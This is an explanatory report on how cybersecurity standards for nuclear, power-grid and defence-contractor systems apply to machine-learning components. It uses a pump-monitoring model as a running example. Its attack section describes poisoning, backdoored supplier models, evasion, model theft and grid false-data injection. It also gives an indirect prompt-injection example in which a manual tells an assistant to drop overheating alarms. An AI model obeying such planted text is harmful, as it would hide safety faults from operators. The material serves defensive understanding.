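# Cybersecurity standards for nuclear, power-grid and defence-contractor systems, and how far they apply to AI-enabled components

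## What are these standards, and what is an AI-enabled component?

Cybersecurity standards are agreed technical documents on how an organisation should protect its computers, networks and data. Defence contractors and the operators of nuclear plants and electricity grids follow some of them voluntarily and others because a law, regulator or contract requires it. Most of these standards were written for conventional software and hardware, meaning programs written line by line and running on devices that an engineer can list. These organisations now also install machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from data instead of written instructions. It is often unclear which existing rules apply to such a model, and what an organisation would have to do to comply.

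### Standards, regulations, guidance and contract clauses

Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a "standard" is voluntary, and a mandatory document is called a "technical regulation". ANSI (2022), the American standards institute, notes that people often confuse the two terms. The cybersecurity field does not follow the WTO's distinction. For example, the "Reliability Standards" for the North American grid are mandatory, and a utility can be fined for breaking them.

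A regulation is legally binding because a government agency adopted it under powers granted by a legislature. The main American example for nuclear power is *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, known as 10 CFR 73.54 because it is section 73.54 in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). It required every company then licensed to run a nuclear power plant to submit a cybersecurity plan by 23 November 2009 for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to review and approve.

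Regulators also publish optional guidance on how to satisfy their regulations. The NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) describes one method the agency's staff will accept for meeting 10 CFR 73.110, a newer alternative to 73.54. A plant that follows the guide knows in advance that the staff accept its method. A plant may use another method, but it has to show that the method satisfies the regulation. The guide also includes a template for a plant's cybersecurity plan, and the plant must follow its plan once the NRC has approved it.

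Drafts carry even less weight. In June 2026 the NRC asked for public comments on *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft released without final staff approval that would extend the same method to plants with older kinds of licence. Some official guidance is not backed by any regulation. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), and they state that everything in it is voluntary.

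A contract clause, unlike all of these, binds a company because the company agrees to it by signing. The US defence department uses such clauses to require companies that handle certain sensitive government information to carry out the security measures in a publication from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The publication would not bind these companies on its own.

A legislature or regulator can also make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into law. The WTO's agreement on *Technical barriers to trade* strongly encourages members to base their own measures on international standards. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, national standards bodies that accept the agreement's code of practice must also start from international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. Voluntary advice agreed by an international committee can therefore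 become a legal duty years later. However, new material on AI does not automatically become binding when it is added to a standard that a US federal regulation incorporates by reference. The regulation incorporates a stated edition, and a later edition has no legal force until the agency amends the regulation.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards through committees of experts from national standards bodies. Together they publish the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security. The IEC also publishes IEC 62443, on the security of industrial control systems, and IEC 61508, on functional safety. Neither organization inspects the companies that use its standards, so a company that wants to be certified against ISO/IEC 27001 hires an independent auditor.

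NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes security catalogues and frameworks and, more recently, guidance on AI. Federal agencies must follow its core security standards, but NIST does not inspect private power stations, and its AI guidance is voluntary.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants, writes the regulations they operate under and inspects them for compliance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered plants to better protect certain computer systems, and in March 2009 it issued a general regulation, 10 CFR 73.54.

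The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit company, drafts the Reliability Standards for the power grid and audits utilities against them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, approves each standard, which makes it mandatory in the United States. FERC can order NERC to write or revise a standard but does not draft one itself.

Nuclear and grid rules can both apply at a nuclear power station, which has a reactor as well as the turbines, generators and transformers that turn the reactor's heat into electricity. In October 2010 the NRC's commissioners decided that 73.54 should also cover equipment on the electricity-generating side if it is relevant to radiological health and safety. Digital devices that had been under FERC's cybersecurity rules moved to the NRC's. A model that monitors a transformer can therefore fall under either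 regulator's rules, depending on where the transformer is.

The defence department enforces its rules as a customer. It checks contractors through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, and a contractor cannot win a contract without the certification it calls for. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) uses the department's newer name, the Department of War.

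### Information technology and operational technology

Most security rules began with information technology (IT), such as email, databases and payroll. Operational technology (OT) consists of computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Examples of OT include the pump controllers in a power station, fire-control systems and electronic door locks.

Security specialists divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a pump in a power station, confidentiality means outsiders cannot read its operating data. Integrity means nobody has altered the readings or the controller's settings without permission. Availability means operators can use the readings and controls when they need them.

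OT engineers usually put availability and safety first, and confidentiality well behind, because physical processes run continuously, often for months between planned stops, and control signals have to arrive within fixed times. If a plant disconnects a pump controller because it suspects an intruder, it may lose the pump, whereas an office can disconnect a file server and only inconvenience its staff. Similarly, locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible for email but dangerous at a control-room console during an emergency. CISA and its partners warn that an AI model can also cause problems by responding too slowly for the equipment it serves.

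Confidentiality still matters in OT. Network and logic diagrams stay useful to an attacker for years, and process data may reveal what a defence contractor is making.

### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm to people, property or the environment from any cause, such as a worn bearing, a tired operator, a flood or a network intruder. Security concerns people who mean to do harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws the line slightly differently, assigning accidents to safety and malicious acts to security, as World Nuclear News reported in *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*. In *Nuclear Safety and Security* (2019), the agency lists theft, sabotage and unauthorised access as security concerns, and gives both fields the same aim of protecting people and the environment from radiation. CISA and its partners use "safety" more narrowly to mean functional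 safety, the part that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed.

Work on one can help or hinder the other, and the NRC's newest licensing rules require designers to consider the two together. They can also lead to different judgements of the same event. Suppose an attacker tampers with a supporting system, and the reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down as designed. Under the definition that NRC staff use, this is not an "adverse impact" as long as no radiological sabotage results. A grid operator may still consider the event serious because it has lost a large power station.

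### What makes a component "AI-enabled"

US law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. CISA and its partners adopt this definition, which is so broad that they count even ladder logic, a decades-old way of programming industrial controllers, as AI. Their advice, however, is aimed at machine learning, large language models and AI agents. The term "AI-enabled component" is narrower and means a part whose output comes from a machine-learning model, within a larger system. CISA calls any operational technology (OT) system or network with at least one AI component an "AI-enabled OT system".

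Recent US federal documents use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", because Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with those terms in new documents other than statutes. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems, and earlier regulations and contracts keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

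A machine-learning component has more parts than an ordinary program. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project to adapt the agency's main catalogue of security controls to AI, lists training and test data, model weights and configuration settings among the parts that may need protection. A large cooling-water pump with sensors for vibration, flow, motor current and bearing temperature shows what each part does.

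Engineers start by collecting readings from the pump in normal operation, for example over a year. They set some aside as test data and use the rest as training data. A training program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model can predict the bearing temperature from the other readings. The engineers then use the test data to check that the predictions also work on readings that were not used in training. The operator installs a file of weights together with software that runs the model.

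Once a minute, the software takes in the live readings, which are the inputs, and the model calculates the bearing temperature it would expect, ŷ. The software compares this with the measured temperature, y, and flags abnormal behaviour when the gap exceeds a threshold τ:

|y − ŷ| > τ

The flag is the output. The threshold is a configuration setting that a person chooses. If it is too low, operators get more false alarms than they can handle, and if it is too high, the model misses real faults.

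In a conventional controller, an engineer can find, read and test the line of code that shuts the pump down above a certain temperature. The model has no such line because what counts as normal is encoded across its weights. Two pumps can therefore run identical software with different weights and behave differently, and retraining can change what the component does without anyone editing the program. Rules that work by listing devices, programs and changes to programs fit such a component poorly. An attacker also has more places to interfere, from the training data to the live sensor readings.

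The weights themselves may be sensitive. CISA and its partners note that process readings such as voltages and flow rates are normally short-lived, but a model trained on them may retain them in statistical form for much longer. Deleting the old readings may therefore not remove the information they reveal.

### One example in three versions

Monitoring a pump or a transformer is a fairly ordinary use of AI in industry. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a plan for voluntary NIST guidance, includes AI-enabled plant monitoring among its examples. CISA and its partners describe a similar fictional case, in which a company wants a model to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead and cut downtime by a quarter. In their example, the company must protect the data in storage and in transit, log every access to it, and keep false alarms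 rare. Oddly, the only risk the company identifies is replacing equipment too early, though failing to predict a breakdown seems at least as serious.

The seriousness of a wrong output depends largely on what the output connects to. The same AI model for a pump or power transformer can come in an advisory, alarm or control version. The table follows examples from CISA and its partners to place each version in the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing a plant's systems into levels, from 0 (sensors and valves) up to 4 and 5 (business networks).

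| Version | What happens when the model flags a reading | Typical level |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | A recommendation, such as "inspect this bearing", goes to an engineer, who decides what to do and when | 3, site-wide supervision |
| Alarm | A warning appears in front of the operator on duty, who is expected to respond promptly | 2, local supervision |
| Control | The component slows or stops the pump, or disconnects the transformer, with no person in between | 1, local controllers |

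The advisory version can work from a copy of the data. CISA and its partners prefer designs where the plant pushes readings out to the model, so the model has no standing connection back into the OT network. The control version has to reach the equipment, so it cannot be separated in this way. The agencies advise operators to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

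The boundaries between the versions are less firm than they look in a table. Operators who have seen a long run of correct alarms may stop checking them, and human review is then mostly nominal. An engineer can also turn the alarm version into the control version in an afternoon by wiring the alarm signal to the pump's shutdown circuit, without changing the data, weights or software.

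## How can a machine-learning component be attacked or fail?

An attacker who wants a pump to break down unnoticed has several ways to make its monitoring model miss a failing bearing. The model can also miss one without an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published as NIST AI 100-2, classifies the attacks. It treats predictive models, such as the pump's, separately from generative models, such as chatbots. It leaves out mistakes that no attacker caused and ordinary break-ins to the computers that run a model, though older taxonomies cover such break-ins.

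The taxonomy sorts attacks partly by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about how the model works but may be able to feed it inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge. Researchers often assume a white-box attacker to test the worst case, so a defence that fails such a test may still stop many real attackers.

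### Poisoning

In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the model during training, usually by adding or changing training data. Suppose an intruder can write to the historian, the database where the plant stores past readings, and raises the bearing temperatures recorded during heavy vibration. The intruder can do this without interfering with the running plant. The model then learns that a hot, shaking bearing is normal. When a bearing fails a year later, the predicted temperature is nearly as high as the measured one, so no alarm sounds.

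Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and engineers will usually notice this when they run the test data. A targeted attack is much harder to catch because it changes the output for only a few chosen cases. A backdoor is also hard to catch because the model errs only when a particular pattern appears, such as an odd combination of flow and motor current. The test data is unlikely to contain that pattern, so the model will probably pass. Someone at a supplier could also alter the weights directly, and the plant would then install an already compromised model.

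Retraining gives an attacker more chances to poison a model. Vassilev and colleagues note that engineers often retrain industrial attack detectors on recent operating data, because a plant's normal signals shift over time. An attacker can imitate a corrupted sensor while that data is being collected, so that the retrained detector later ignores the real attack. The documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory also involved models that kept learning after release: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. A pump model that engineers train once, on data they have checked, is harder to poison.

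### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a trained model's inputs, often very slightly, to get a wrong output without altering the model. If the pump's bearing is at 78 °C and the model predicts 65 °C from the other readings, the gap is 13 °C, which exceeds the 10 °C threshold and raises a flag. If the attacker shifts the vibration and flow readings until the model predicts 70 °C, the gap falls to 8 °C and the flag disappears, even though the temperature reading is correct.

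This is probably harder than fooling an image classifier, the usual subject of such research, because a pump's flow and motor current must stay consistent. The attacker also needs either inside knowledge or a lot of practice. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The pump model makes one prediction a minute, so 1,000 queries to the live system would take almost 17 hours, and any failed attempt might set off an alarm. An attacker with a stolen copy of the model could practise on it without that risk.

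Real attackers may use simpler methods. The taxonomy cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without mathematical optimisation. In a plant, a similarly crude attack would replace the temperature reading with a normal one, which would defeat a conventional alarm just as well as a machine-learning component.

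Defences against evasion have a poor record. Adversarial training, one of the more promising, adds altered examples with the correct labels to the training data, but it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary data. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences, and Tramèr and colleagues got past 13. Only test results support most defences so far, with no proof that they will hold against a new attack.

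### Theft of the model or its data

An attacker may copy the weights file from a poorly protected server. In model extraction, the attacker instead queries the model many times and uses the outputs to build a copy that performs about as well as the original. A copy is often most useful for planning other attacks, because an attacker who has the weights no longer has to guess how the model will respond.

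Other attackers want the training data. By querying the model, they may learn whether a particular record was in the training set, get help reconstructing records, or discover general properties of the data. For a defence contractor, general properties such as the share of time a machine runs at full load may be the most sensitive. Differential privacy, the standard protection, limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. It does not stop someone from copying the model, and Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies in which it failed to hide properties of the data as a whole.

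### Prompt injection

The pump model takes in only numbers, so nobody can give it instructions. But if the plant added a language-model assistant to read alarms, maintenance notes and manuals and draft work orders, its operator's instructions and the documents it reads would both reach it as text through the same channel. It might then treat a sentence in a document as a command.

In direct prompt injection, the person using the assistant types text meant to override its rules. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants such text where the assistant will read it. For example, a supplier's manual could contain hidden wording that tells the assistant to leave overheating alarms out of its summaries, and the engineer who asked for a summary would see nothing odd. Similar attacks can make an assistant leak restricted data or stop working.

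Vassilev and colleagues found in 2025 that models remained highly vulnerable to direct attacks despite a growing number of proposed defences. They suggest that designers of the surrounding system assume the model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it. An assistant that can only draft work orders is therefore much safer than one that can also change a pump's settings.

### Failures without an attacker

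In most plants, a model will probably fail more often for ordinary reasons than because of an attack. One such reason is drift, the loss of accuracy as real conditions move away from the training data. Drift can hide faults as well as cause false alarms. For example, if engineers fit a new bearing that runs 8 °C cooler than the old one, the model still predicts the old temperature. A fault that heats the new bearing by 15 °C then brings it only 7 °C above the prediction, which is below the 10 °C threshold, so the fault is not flagged.

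Retraining fixes drift only if the recent data comes from healthy equipment. If a bearing has been wearing out slowly for months, retraining makes the model treat a worn bearing as normal, much as a poisoning attack would.

Some inputs are unlike the training data from the start. A year of readings from one pump may include few start-ups and no example of the fault that matters most. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report on electricity transmission and distribution, gives the example of a utility with records of only a dozen transformer failures. Engineers can add simulated failures, but a simulation leaves out cases its makers did not think of. Bad data also causes models to make errors. For example, a zero in a utility's database may be a true reading or the result of a sensor going offline.

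Even a very accurate model can produce enough false alarms to exhaust its operators. The pump model makes 1,440 predictions a day. If it wrongly flags one healthy reading in a thousand, a plant with 200 such pumps gets 288 false alarms a day. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Operators who trust a model too much may also overlook problems it doesn't detect, and over the years they may forget how to run the equipment without it.

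### False-data injection in a power grid

Grid operators use an older, non-AI method to catch bad readings, and attackers can get around it with some algebra. Operators cannot measure everything directly, so they collect readings from many meters and calculate the state of the grid that fits them best. Engineers call this state estimation. In its simplified form,

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of meter readings and x is the state, meaning the voltage phase angles at the grid's junctions, or buses. H is a matrix that describes how each reading depends on the state, and e is measurement error. The operator's software finds the estimate x̂ that brings the predicted readings Hx̂ as close as possible to the actual readings z. It then calculates the size of the remaining gap, called the residual:

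r = ‖z − Hx̂‖

If r exceeds a threshold, some of the readings are probably wrong, and the software raises an alarm.

Liu, Ning and Reiter published an analysis of how to defeat this test in 2011, and Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, restate it. The attacker picks a false change in the state, c, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate then becomes x̂ + c, and the gap is the same as before:

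(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

A small grid of three buses, joined in a triangle by identical lines, shows why. The angle at bus 3 is set to zero, so the only unknowns are x₁ and x₂, the angles at buses 1 and 2. In suitable units, the flow is x₁ from bus 1 to bus 3, x₂ from bus 2 to bus 3, and x₁ − x₂ from bus 1 to bus 2. Each flow has its own meter, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The alarm threshold is 0.5.

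| Case | Readings z | Estimate x̂ | Predicted readings Hx̂ | Residual r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (10.1, 5.9, 3.9) | (10, 6) | (10, 6, 4) | 0.17 |
| Attacker adds 3 to the first meter only | (13.1, 5.9, 3.9) | (12, 7) | (12, 7, 5) | 1.91 |
| Attacker uses c = (3, 0), so a = Hc = (3, 0, 3) | (13.1, 5.9, 6.9) | (13, 6) | (13, 6, 7) | 0.17 |

Without an attack, the three readings disagree slightly because of measurement error. The clumsy attack on one meter makes them disagree badly and sets off the alarm. When the attacker changes the first and third meters together, the readings agree exactly as well as before. The operator believes 7 units are flowing from bus 1 to bus 2, when the true figure is about 4, and might disconnect a line that is not overloaded.

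The attacker needs to know H and control every meter whose reading has to change. Operators can make this much harder by securing a well-chosen subset of meters, although Chen and colleagues point out that the equipment for this is expensive.

### What learned detectors change

The residual test checks only whether the readings agree with one another. A machine-learning detector can also check whether they resemble the grid's normal readings. Engineers train it on many examples of normal and falsified readings. In the triangle, it might learn that x₁ almost never reaches 13 while x₂ stays at 6, and so flag the attack that the residual test missed. However, the attacker can evade the detector by making a further small change to the readings that causes it to classify them as normal and still keeps them consistent with one another.

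Chen and colleagues tested this in simulation, on standard model grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses. They generated all the data, varying electricity demand randomly within 20% of its usual level and adding measurement noise. They trained their basic detector on 5,000 normal and 5,000 falsified sets of readings. Their white-box attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify up to half of the grid's state variables.

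The tests covered four conventional fixed defences, two of them forms of adversarial training. The defended detectors correctly classified 89.5% to 98.9% of normal readings and ordinary false-data attacks, but caught none of the attacks in which the false data was tailored to the detector.

The team's solution is to keep changing what the attacker has to fool. The operator runs ten versions of the detector, which vote, and replaces them regularly. This caught 94.2% of the tailored attacks. The operator can also adjust the electrical properties of some lines, which changes H. In the triangle, reducing the reactance of the line between buses 1 and 2 by a sixth would multiply its flow by 1.2, so the attacker would have to add 3.6 to the third meter instead of 3. Small line adjustments alone caught at most 9% of the tailored attacks. Combined with the voting detectors, they caught more than 99%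 and raised the cost of running the 14-bus grid by only about 0.1%.

But the comparison is biased toward the changing defence, because the fixed defences faced an attacker who knew their current settings, while the changing defence faced one with outdated knowledge. An intruder with lasting access to the control centre might do much better against it. Larger false changes were also harder to hide, which limits what an attacker can achieve. The tests did not involve a real grid, and the paper leaves communication delays and irregular real-world data to future work.

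Newer research covers subtler signs of an attack. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) concerns false readings that can be detected because they contain too little noise. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) concerns attacks that change the readings only slightly.

### Tests on data from a real reactor

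Nuclear researchers have used recordings from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University, to test whether a model can detect falsified sensor signals. Their experiments don't cover whether an attacker could fool the model.

*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) deals with replay attacks, in which an attacker records a reactor's signals and later plays them back in place of the live ones. The control room then sees normal readings whatever the reactor is doing. The attacker needs access to the signals but no knowledge of the detector. The researchers trained neural networks only on normal operation and looked for unusual gaps between predicted and received signals, as the pump model does. They tested the method on several falsified signals at once.

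A companion study, *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025), used only about 80 hours of data, consisting of nine signals from 47 complete runs of about an hour and a half each, plus 24 short recordings of emergency shutdowns. The recordings also varied because operators responded differently to similar conditions. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) goes further by identifying which sensors are wrong and for how long. It names the shortage of real data and the rarity of abnormal events as obstacles for the whole field.

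Commercial reactors run for months at a time, so a detector that works on PUR-1's short runs would need to be tested again on them. The PUR-1 teams had data from a real reactor, but their attacker did not try to evade the model. Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who does try to evade the detector, but only on simulated grids.

### Consequences by use case

Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory described what ten kinds of attack could do to each of a range of grid applications. The attack types come from a list by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. The team then ranked the applications by factors such as the size and length of a power cut, danger to people, damage to equipment and cost.

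| Use of AI | Example of a successful attack | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | False temperature or vibration readings lead to early or missed maintenance | Lowest |
| Checking models against a central data store | Mislabelled data leads engineers to accept a bad model or reject a good one | Moderate |
| Locating faults on lines | Injected noise hides the fault's true position and delays repairs | Moderate to high |
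| Autonomous grid control | False frequency data makes the system split the grid or reconnect a line wrongly | Highest |

The advisory version of the pump or transformer model belongs in the lowest category, and a version that disconnects a transformer automatically is much closer to the highest. The rankings are judgements and do not include estimates of how likely each attack is. Stewart and colleagues warn that the same application could rank higher in another utility, depending on how people rely on it. They considered only grids, and a missed fault in a nuclear plant's cooling pump could be far more serious than one in an ordinary distribution transformer. The report names prompt injection as a key risk but does not include it in the ten categories, so the rankings are of little use for assessing language-model assistants.

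Unusually, the report also ranks the consequences of not using AI. It rates them high for fault detection, because slower detection means longer power cuts and, in dry areas, a greater danger of wildfire from fallen lines. It cites a system at the utility Entergy Louisiana that reportedly prevented 536 outages. The report rates the consequences low for predictive maintenance, which is hard to reconcile with its warning that undetected wear may end in "catastrophic failures and costly replacements". For autonomous grid control, it rates them only moderate, but it puts a successful attack on such a system in the highest category.

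## What do the ISO/IEC 27000 standards cover?

The ISO/IEC 27000 family consists of international standards on protecting information. Organisations of any size and in any industry can use them, and they apply to a machine-learning model in the same way as to a payroll database. The central standard, ISO/IEC 27001, requires an organisation to run an information security management system (ISMS), which consists of its policies, risk assessment and controls. The organisation decides which parts of its business the system covers and how much risk to accept. Two power companies with identical machine-learning models can therefore both comply and still protect those models very differently.

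### What each standard is for

The ISO/IEC 27000 family has about 100 standards, according to *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (ISO27001security, 2026), an article on a specialist website. The official overview, ISO/IEC 27000, was published in July 2026 under the title *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2026). It lists 18 of the standards by function, and none of the 18 is about AI. Many of them share that main title, so people refer to them by number.

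ISO/IEC 27001 sets the requirements for an information security management system (ISMS), and a company must meet all of them to be certified. ISO/IEC 27002 describes 93 controls, such as access control, logging and change management, and advises how to carry out each one. ISO/IEC 27005 explains how to assess and treat risks, and ISO/IEC 27019 adapts the 27002 controls to the control systems of energy companies. Requirements in 27001 use the word "shall" and advice in 27002 uses "should", so an auditor can fail a company for having no risk assessment, but not for keeping its logs differently from how 27002 recommends.

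National bodies often adopt these texts unchanged. India's version of 27002, for example, is the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). Annex A of 27001 lists the same 93 controls in brief. The previous edition had 114, and 11 of the current ones are new, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. None of the 93 titles mentions AI or machine learning. The guidance in 27002 on security monitoring mentions both, but as tools that a security team might use to spot intruders.

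### From scope to Statement of Applicability

Suppose a company has installed the alarm version of the pump model in the control room of its gas-fired power station. The current edition of 27001, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), sets out a fixed series of decisions for the company to make.

The company must first set the scope of its ISMS and write it down, under clause 4.3. It has to consider its own circumstances, the requirements of regulators and customers, and where its work depends on other organisations. The clause does not list any systems that must be included, so the scope may cover the whole station, the control room or only the head office.

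Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment. The company identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information within the scope, and gives each risk an owner. It estimates how likely each risk is and how bad the consequences would be, then compares the result with limits it set beforehand.

ISO/IEC 27001 does not prescribe a scale for scoring risk. Suppose the company scores consequences and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies the two numbers and accepts any risk of 8 or less. It gives poisoned training data a 4 for consequences, because a broken pump could reduce the station's output for weeks, and a 2 for likelihood. The result is 8, so the company may accept the risk and do nothing more. A competitor with the same pump and scores but a limit of 6 would have to act. Both companies can conform to the standard, but it requires repeated assessments to give consistent,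 valid and comparable results, which should stop a company from changing its scoring to avoid a result it dislikes.

ISO/IEC 27005 describes two ways of finding risks. A company can list its assets, such as the weights file and the historian, and ask what could happen to each, or it can start from an event it fears, such as a pump breaking down without warning, and work back to the causes. The second method is more likely to reveal drift, because drift doesn't damage any of the listed assets.

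Under clause 6.1.3, the company decides how to treat the risks it will not accept. It might avoid a risk by not connecting the model to the pump's shutdown circuit, share it with a supplier through a contract, or reduce it with controls. The controls can come from any source, including the company's own engineers, but the company must compare them with Annex A to check that it has not left out any necessary ones.

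It records the result in a Statement of Applicability. This document lists the necessary controls, the reasons for including them and whether the company has implemented them. It also gives a reason for leaving out any control in Annex A. Part of the power company's statement might look like this:

| Control | Decision | Reason | Implemented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.32 Change management | Included | Retraining can change which faults the model flags | Yes |
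| 8.15 Logging | Included | Engineers need to know who has edited the training data | Not yet |
| 8.30 Outsourced development | Excluded | The company's own engineers build and train the model | n/a |
| Bearing inspection before retraining (the company's own control) | Included | Readings from a worn bearing would teach the model that wear is normal | Yes |

If the company later buys a model from a supplier, its reason for excluding 8.30 no longer holds. Most real statements are also less specific than the table suggests. They cover a whole organisation with one line per control, so a company could justify all 93 lines without mentioning the pump model.

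Finally, the company writes a treatment plan, and the risk owners approve it and accept the remaining risk. Clause 8.2 requires a new assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur. The company decides whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate shows that an independent auditor found a company's ISMS in line with 27001. According to BSI, the British standards body, auditors check and certify the conformity of the management system. The introduction to ISO/IEC 27001 adds that people can use the standard to assess whether an organisation can meet its own security requirements. The auditor therefore largely measures the company against limits that the company chose.

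Certification is still worth something, because many uncertified companies have not assessed their risks, put people in charge of them, or arranged internal audits and management reviews. A certified company must have done all of these, since it cannot skip any requirement in clauses 4 to 10.

But the certificate is not evidence that the pump model detects failing bearings or would be hard for an intruder to poison, because auditors mostly look at procedures and a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. If the company retrains its model every month, it will install about 36 sets of weights over those three years, and the auditor may see the paperwork for two or three of them.

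The scope can limit the certificate much further. If the scope is "customer billing systems at head office", the company can truthfully advertise that it is certified to ISO/IEC 27001 although no auditor has visited its control room. Even a scope of "operation of the control room" may leave out the model, for example if a data team at head office trains it and the control room only receives the alarms. Clause 4.3 requires the company to consider dependence on work done by other organisations, but an auditor of the control room has little reason to examine how another department collected the training data.

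A certificate's scope may be narrow for good reasons. Companies often begin by certifying one department, and a plant may follow an industrial standard in its control room instead. A customer who relies on the certificate should still ask for the scope and the Statement of Applicability, and check whether they cover the live model, its training data and the computers used for retraining.

### What ISO/IEC 27019 adds for energy companies

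ISO/IEC 27019 gives information security guidance to companies that produce, transmit, store or distribute electricity, gas, oil or heat. ISO27001security explains that energy companies need more specific advice than ISO/IEC 27002 gives because process control runs in real time and can endanger people and the environment. The second edition of ISO/IEC 27019 appeared in October 2024, and the European standards body CEN adopted it in December 2025 as *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025).

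Its scope is much more concrete than 27001's. It lists industrial controllers, digital sensors, historians, protection relays, safety controllers and remote maintenance systems, along with all software installed on them. The list does not mention AI, but it clearly covers the alarm version of the pump model. Coverage of the advisory version is less certain. If that version runs on a cloud service and uses a copy of the data, a company could argue that it is outside the "process control domain". The general advice in 27002 would then apply without the additions for energy.

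Some of the 12 additional controls concern places, such as control centres, equipment rooms and unstaffed sites. Others concern old equipment that the company cannot easily update, connections to other companies' control systems, and emergency communication. The control on securing process data in transit is probably the most useful for the pump model, because an attacker who cannot alter readings on their way from the sensors has fewer ways to feed it false data. Another control, on the integrity and availability of safety functions, matters once someone connects the model to the shutdown circuit. CEN's text presents all 12 as controls that a company can consider in addition to Annex A, so a company may leave them out.

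ISO/IEC 27019 also widens the range of consequences that a risk assessment considers. An office-based assessment might score a pump failure by the cost of repair. An energy company should also consider how many people would lose their supply, whether anyone could be hurt and how other essential services would be affected. For the power company above, this could raise the consequence score for poisoning from 4 to 5. The risk would then score 10, and the company could no longer accept it without treatment.

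The 2024 edition of 27019 still excludes process control in nuclear facilities. A company with a gas-fired station and a nuclear one could therefore use 27019 for a pump model at the first site but not for an identical model at the second. The withdrawn edition, ISO/IEC (2017), referred users to IEC 62645, a nuclear cybersecurity standard. The current edition refers them instead to IEC 63096, a catalogue of security controls for nuclear plants, so guides that still cite IEC 62645 as the reference for nuclear facilities are out of date. Any organisation can use 27001, so a nuclear operator can hold a certificate for its offices, or even for its plant, but the certificate has no bearing on whether it meets its nuclear regulator's rules.

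### The controls tested on the pump model

The controls in 27002 mostly protect files, networks and accounts, all of which a machine-learning component depends on. They are weaker against problems in what the model has learned. In the table below, "covered" means a company could follow the guidance as it stands, "partly" means the guidance helps but leaves an important part for the company to work out, and "missing" means no control deals with the problem directly. The ratings are judgements, and an expert auditor might rate some items one step higher or lower.

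| Problem | Relevant controls | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning: an intruder edits readings in the historian | Access control (5.15), logging (8.15) | Covered | Few people can edit the data, and logs record who did |
| Poisoning: someone alters the weights on their way from the supplier | Supply chain (5.21), cryptography (8.24) | Covered | A digital signature or hash reveals the change |
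| Poisoning: the supplier's model contains a backdoor | Supply chain (5.21), testing (8.29) | Partly | The company should seek assurance that there are no unwanted features, but has no method for finding one |
| Evasion: an attacker falsifies live readings | Network separation (8.22), input checks (8.26) | Partly | Separation keeps many attackers out, but plausible false values pass the checks |
| Evasion: small changes to the readings mislead the model | Testing (8.29) | Missing | No attack test and no acceptable failure rate |
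| Theft: an intruder copies the weights file | Inventory (5.9), access restriction (8.3), cryptography (8.24) | Covered | The file needs the same protection as any valuable document |
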